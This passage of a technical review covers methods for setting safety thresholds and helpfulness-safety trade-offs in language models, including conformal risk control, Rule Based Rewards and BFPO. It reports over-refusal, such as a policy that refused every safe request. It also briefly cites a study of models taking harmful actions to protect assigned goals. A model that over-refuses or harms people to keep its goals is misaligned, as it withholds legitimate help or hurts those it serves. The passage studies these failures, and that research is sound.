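The true relation between score and risk may not follow a logistic curve, especially at the low probabilities where developers would want a strict limit. Conformal methods don't assume a curve. They test thresholds on labelled examples and choose one with a guarantee on the error rate.

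In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) developed such a method for machine-generated scores of qualities like toxicity. They note that these scores have no inherent scale. A sentence scored 0.85 for toxicity could be very toxic in a workplace conversation but acceptable in historical research.

To calibrate the threshold λ, the developer samples several responses to each of many prompts, and people rate how harmful each response is, with a rating of 0 for a refusal. For each prompt and each possible λ, the method keeps the responses with a machine score below λ and records the worst human rating among them. Raising λ admits more responses, so this worst rating can only stay the same or rise. The method then estimates the risk over all prompts and adds a margin for sampling error. It chooses the highest λ for which the estimate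 plus the margin stays within the limit, both at that λ and at every lower one. In use, the system can return any response that scores below λ, and it refuses if none does.

The risk can be the average rating over all prompts or the average over only the worst cases. If the worst rating is 0 on 95% of prompts and 0.8 on the rest, the overall average is 0.04, but the worst tenth of prompts averages 0.4. Under Safe RLHF's cost limit, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Limiting the average of the worst tenth leaves much less room for this.

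Adding the same offset to the scores for every prompt, or changing their unit, changes the threshold λ but not which responses pass. The guarantee holds even if the machine scores match human ratings poorly, but λ then has to be strict, so the system refuses more often.

Like Safe RLHF's cost limit, the guarantee applies to all prompts taken together, so the risk it allows on dangerous prompts depends on how common they are. The main theorem holds only as the number of labelled prompts grows, although a more conservative variant covers small samples. Chen and colleagues suggest that the negative score of a Bradley-Terry reward model could replace the human rating. That would bring back the original problem, because the limit and the refusal's rating of 0 would then be points on a scale with an arbitrary zero.

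A system can meet any limit by refusing everything, so a guarantee means little without a measure of usefulness. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem with filters for false claims, which often leave answers incomplete or unhelpful. It proposes calibrating the distribution the model samples from instead of filtering its answers. In *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025), the main model acts on its own within a risk budget and otherwise passes a shortlist of actions to a human or a more careful "guardian" model. A single calibrated threshold determines when it does this, and the method doesn't need weights for helpfulness and safety.

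### Labels against comparisons

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, compared thresholds set from labels with thresholds set from preferences, but in simulated robots rather than language models. They wanted to select safe recordings from a mixed collection for a new policy to imitate. A recording is unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget. They trained a safety score on comparisons of short clips, then used yes-or-no labels on 200 recordings to choose the threshold.

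Their procedure begins with a strict threshold that keeps the top 15% of recordings, including about 30 of the 200 labelled ones. Suppose the developer wants at most 25% of the selected recordings to be unsafe and accepts a 10% risk of a false certificate. If 4 of the 30 are unsafe, the threshold passes, because in a large collection with a true share just over 25%, the chance of seeing 4 or fewer is 9.8%. If 5 are unsafe, the procedure stops without a certificate, because the chance of seeing 5 or fewer is 20%. After each pass it tries a looser threshold, and it returns the last one that passed.

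The table shows on how many of the 15 tasks the resulting policy stayed within its cost budget.

| Information used to select recordings | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, with a threshold from 200 labels | 12 |
| 200 labels alone, used to train a classifier | 11 |
| Comparisons, with a threshold from held-out comparisons | 4 |
| A label on every recording | 12 |

Haroon and Fleming set the label-free threshold at the 90th percentile of scores among recordings whose clips had lost comparisons. Another percentile might have worked better, so the result doesn't show how well the best preference-based threshold could do. But a developer can't find that percentile from comparisons. When nearly every recording in a collection is over budget, the safer of two clips usually comes from an unsafe recording too, and the preference-based threshold failed on all the speed-limited tasks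 where safe recordings were scarce.

The classifier's result suggests that the labels mattered more than the comparisons. This may not hold for language models, because safety in these tasks depends on a few easily separated features, such as a robot's speed. The labels also came from the simulator's cost function, so they contained no human error.

The procedure issued certificates on only 4 of the 15 tasks and used a cautious, uncertified selection for the others. The number of labels needed for a certificate depends on how far the share of unsafe recordings in the cleanest possible selection is below the limit. An even chance of a certificate required 140 labels when that share was 12.7 percentage points below the limit, and 1,064 when it was 3.7 points below.

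The 10% limit on errors applies to all runs of the procedure, including those that end without a certificate. On one task, the procedure issued a certificate for only 5% of the random samples of labels, and all of those certificates were wrong. A developer should therefore not trust a certificate on a task where the procedure rarely issues one.

### Fitting the exchange rate

A perfectly calibrated threshold still doesn't show whether a much more helpful response is worth a slightly higher risk. To find out, a developer can show annotators pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which one they would prefer overall, and fit

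P(y₁ preferred overall) = σ(w_h Δh + w_s Δs),

where Δh and Δs are the differences between the two responses' helpfulness and safety scores. Each model's per-prompt offset cancels in its difference, and the fitted weights absorb the scales.

For example, suppose y₁ scores 2 points higher on helpfulness and 1 point lower on safety than y₂, and annotators are evenly split. Then 2w_h − w_s = 0, so safety needs twice the weight of helpfulness. If the developer retrains the safety model and its scores double, y₁ scores 2 points lower on safety. The equation becomes 2w_h − 2w_s = 0, so the weights must be equal, although the annotators accept the same trade-off.

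An even split determines only the ratio of the weights. Suppose that, on the original scale, 73% of annotators choose y₁ in another pair, where it is 2 points more helpful but half a point less safe. Then 2w_h − 0.5w_s = 1, which together with the first equation gives w_h = 1 and w_s = 2. The fit predicts that 12% would choose y₁ if it were 2 points less safe instead of half a point. Only the ratio matters for training the policy, because the developer can adjust the overall size of the weights through the KL penalty.

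The data need to include pairs in which each response is better on one of the two qualities. If one response is better on both, any positive weights predict the right choice, so the only information such pairs give about the weights is how often annotators agree.

Errors in the scores distort the weights. If half of the variance in the safety differences is random error and the two scores are uncorrelated, ordinary linear regression would halve the safety weight. Logistic regression has a similar bias. The smaller weight is useful for predicting annotators' choices from the noisy score, but it understates how much the annotators care about safety.

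The formula also assumes that a one-point difference in safety always matters equally. Annotators might accept a one-point drop in safety between two harmless answers about baking, but not between a safe and an unsafe answer about explosives. The developer can fit separate weights for different types of prompt, and offsets don't interfere with this. But if the weight changes at the point where responses become unsafe, the regression needs a safety score whose zero marks that point. Labels on single responses can provide that zero.

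Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, used regression to join two scales that had even less in common. They asked a language model which of two goals would be worse to lose and, separately, which of two harms was more severe. They fitted a Bradley-Terry scale to each set of answers, with an average of zero. No comparison included both a goal and a harm, so nothing connected the zeros or units of the two scales. They then standardised both scales and fitted

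D = α + β_G G − β_H H

to the model's choices in cases where it could keep a goal only by causing a harm. G is the importance of the goal, H is the severity of the harm, and D is the log-odds of choosing the harm.

This regression needs the constant α because the zero points of G and H don't cancel the way they do in a comparison of two responses to one prompt. If α = −1, β_G = 1 and β_H = 2, a goal one standard deviation above average balances a harm of average severity. The slopes put G and H on a common scale, so standardising them beforehand doesn't affect the predictions. Different units would only lead to different slopes.

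Jaipersaud and Creager tested their fit by leaving out entire goals or harms and then predicting the choices that involved them. A developer could test an exchange rate between helpfulness and safety in the same way, by leaving out whole types of prompt. But the rate should come from people's choices, since a language model's choices show only how the model behaves.

### Rule Based Rewards

OpenAI researchers fitted safety weights on top of an existing helpfulness model, but they took the correct rankings from a written policy instead of asking annotators for overall judgements. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, began with a policy that sets out which requests the model should refuse, which it should answer, and how. They broke this policy down into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental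 language". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and these probabilities become features φ_i. There are also five features for broader classes, from "ideal" to "contains disallowed content". The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + Σ w_i φ_i.

The helpfulness score has a fixed weight of 1, so the w_i are in units of helpfulness. For every pair in which the policy ranks response a above response b, the loss is

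max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a)).

This hinge loss is zero when a scores at least one point higher than b, and otherwise it grows with the shortfall. The helpfulness model's per-prompt offset cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

Suppose the helpfulness model gives a good refusal 0.5 and a response with disallowed content 2.5, and the only rule subtracts w for disallowed content. The refusal has to score at least one point higher, so the loss is max(0, 3 − w) and w has to be at least 3. If the helpfulness scores double to 1 and 5, the loss becomes max(0, 5 − w). With the old weight of 3, the disallowed response would score 2 and the refusal 1, so the policy would learn to give the disallowed response. The weight has to rise to 5 rather than 6, because the required margin doesn't double. Mu and colleagues report that refitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

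In the original example, weights of 3, 10 and 100 would all give a loss of zero, because the weight only has to be large enough to produce the right order. The fitted weight therefore doesn't measure how bad disallowed content is. Mu and colleagues limited the weights with weight decay, which shrinks them during fitting. They also tried setting weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content, and then multiplying them all by 10. The hand-set weights generally made the model refuse more safe requests than the fitted ones did, but they could also make it safer.

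The training data consisted of about 6,700 prompts with four synthetic responses each. For a request the model should refuse, these were typically one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the disallowed content. People labelled only 518 responses, which the team used to improve the instructions for the model that judges the statements. The team used more data than the fit needed, since about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

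Mu and colleagues subtracted the ideal response's reward from the others before plotting them, because different prompts can have different base rewards. The helpfulness model alone did not separate ideal refusals, flawed refusals and disallowed content. Adding the rules put the three groups in the right order.

The table shows the human evaluation of three policies. One learned only from helpfulness data, one learned from both helpfulness data and human safety comparisons, and one learned from the rules. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages.

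| Training | Free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Mu and colleagues use the F1 score to argue that the rules give the best balance, but that score assumes a particular trade-off by treating the two percentages symmetrically. If a developer adds the two failure rates, weighting a percentage point of disallowed content k times as heavily as a point of needless refusals, the policy trained with rules is best only when k is between about 0.3 and 4.5. Above 4.5, the policy trained on human safety data is better. Many developers would choose a higher value for serious harms, and probably a lower one for mild rudeness. On a separate set of unsafe requests from real users, an automatic check found disallowed content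 in 4.0% of responses from the policy trained with rules and 0.2% from the one trained on human data.

### Ranking responses by hand

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, also started from a ranking they chose themselves. They put safe and helpful responses first, followed by safe but unhelpful ones, then unsafe and unhelpful ones. They put unsafe but helpful responses last. Their reasoning was that detailed harmful instructions do more damage than vague ones.

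Their method, BFPO, trains the policy directly, without reward models. For each pair, it needs to know which response is more helpful and whether each response is safe. It then sets a target for how much training should favour the more helpful response:

target = 1.5 × (1 if the more helpful response is safe) − 0.5 × (1 if the less helpful response is safe) − 0.5.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target |
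|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

A negative target trains the policy towards the less helpful response. BFPO uses labels and the order of helpfulness instead of scores, so offsets and units don't affect it. But it doesn't account for the size of the helpfulness difference, so a slightly clearer answer counts as much as one that solves the user's whole problem.

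Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with four responses that, in order of helpfulness, are safe, unsafe, safe and unsafe. If we fit a score for each response to the six targets by least squares, the safe responses get 0.625 and 0.375, and the unsafe ones get −0.625 and −0.375. The gap between the lower-scoring safe response and the higher-scoring unsafe one is three times the gap between the two safe ones. This ratio follows from constants in the formula that Zhang and colleagues chose rather than fitted to people's overall judgements.

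The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on helpfulness and safety data. When prompts tried to elicit harmful content, 95.2% of its responses were harmless, compared with 39.7% for DPO on a simple mixture of the same data. Its AlpacaEval score was slightly lower, at 13.3 against 14.7. DPO on the safety data alone gave 96.9% harmless responses but an AlpacaEval score of 4.3.

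Changing the last constant in the formula from 0.5 to 0 lowered the share of harmless responses to 92.9% and the AlpacaEval score to 12.8. When Zhang and colleagues also stopped drawing equal numbers of examples from the two data sets, the figures were 88.8% and 15.6. So the trade-off depended on the mix of training data as well as on the constants.

### Whose judgement?

A fitted exchange rate reflects the preferences of the people who made the judgements, and different groups can have different rates. Suppose half of the annotators would give up 4 points of helpfulness for a point of safety, and the other half only 1. A regression on all their choices gives a rate in between, which might suit neither group. Users, and people who could be harmed by a response but never see it, might choose differently. Mu and colleagues assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on a policy.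 The rankings are then easier to inspect than annotators' choices, but someone still has to decide who counts as a stakeholder.

Annotators can also lack information. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some annotators preferred responses that gave users at risk of self-harm the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped people elsewhere. A regression on such judgements would reproduce the mistake.

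The choice of examples matters too. The first policy that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety data refused every safe request in their evaluation. Only a third of the safe training prompts included a bad refusal for comparison, so the reward model had not learned that refusing safe requests was wrong. The team had to replace some of the other responses with refusals and retrain the reward model.

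Errors in labels on single responses can move the border between safe and unsafe. If annotators miss 30% of unsafe responses but never mislabel safe ones, the probability that they label a response unsafe is 0.7 times the true probability. A fitted probability of 50% then corresponds to a true probability of 71%. If errors are equally common in both directions, the 50% point stays where it is, but lower thresholds still move. With an error rate of 5% each way, a fitted probability of 10% corresponds to a true probability of 5.6%.

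Conformal methods have the same weakness, because their guarantee applies only to what the labels measure. Haroon and Fleming mislabelled up to 30% of the comparisons behind their safety score, and the rate of false certificates still stayed within the 10% limit. This result depended on the calibration sample being labelled correctly. If those labels missed 30% of unsafe recordings, a certificate that at most 25% of recordings were unsafe would guarantee only that at most 36% were.

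### When the calibration expires

How much work recalibration takes depends on what has changed.

| Change | Labelled examples | What to refit |
|---|---|---|
| New safety model | Keep them and score them again | Probabilities, threshold and weights |
| New helpfulness model | Keep them and score them again | Weights |
| New policy or new kinds of prompt | Collect and label new ones | Probabilities, threshold and weights |
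| New standard for what is unsafe | Label the old ones again | Probabilities, threshold and weights |

Retraining a reward model is the easy case, because the labels are attached to the responses and still apply when the scores change. The developer only has to keep the labelled responses out of the new model's training data, since otherwise the scores will look more accurate on these responses than they are on new ones.

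A change in the policy is harder to handle, because training shifts the policy toward responses that score well. Suppose that 1% of the responses that pass a safety threshold are actually unsafe, and that the helpfulness model scores them 3 points higher than the safe ones. With β = 1 in the KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies their odds by about 20, so about 17% of passing responses are unsafe after training. The guarantee no longer holds because the responses have changed, even though the threshold, the safety model and the labels have not. The falling label accuracy of Safe RLHF's cost model may be a related case.

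Haroon and Fleming's certificate covers the recordings but not the policy trained on them. In a simulated swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected recordings were unsafe, below the 25% limit, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. They therefore also tested each finished policy on 2,000 new episodes, and could confirm that the expected cost was within budget on 10 of the 15 tasks. For a language model, the equivalent is to label a fresh sample of the final policy's responses.

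*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, which controls risk over the long run without assuming that new cases resemble old ones. These methods become more cautious after observed failures and less cautious after successes. They need continuing feedback on which responses were harmful, and because they limit only the long-run average, the system can still do much worse for a time.
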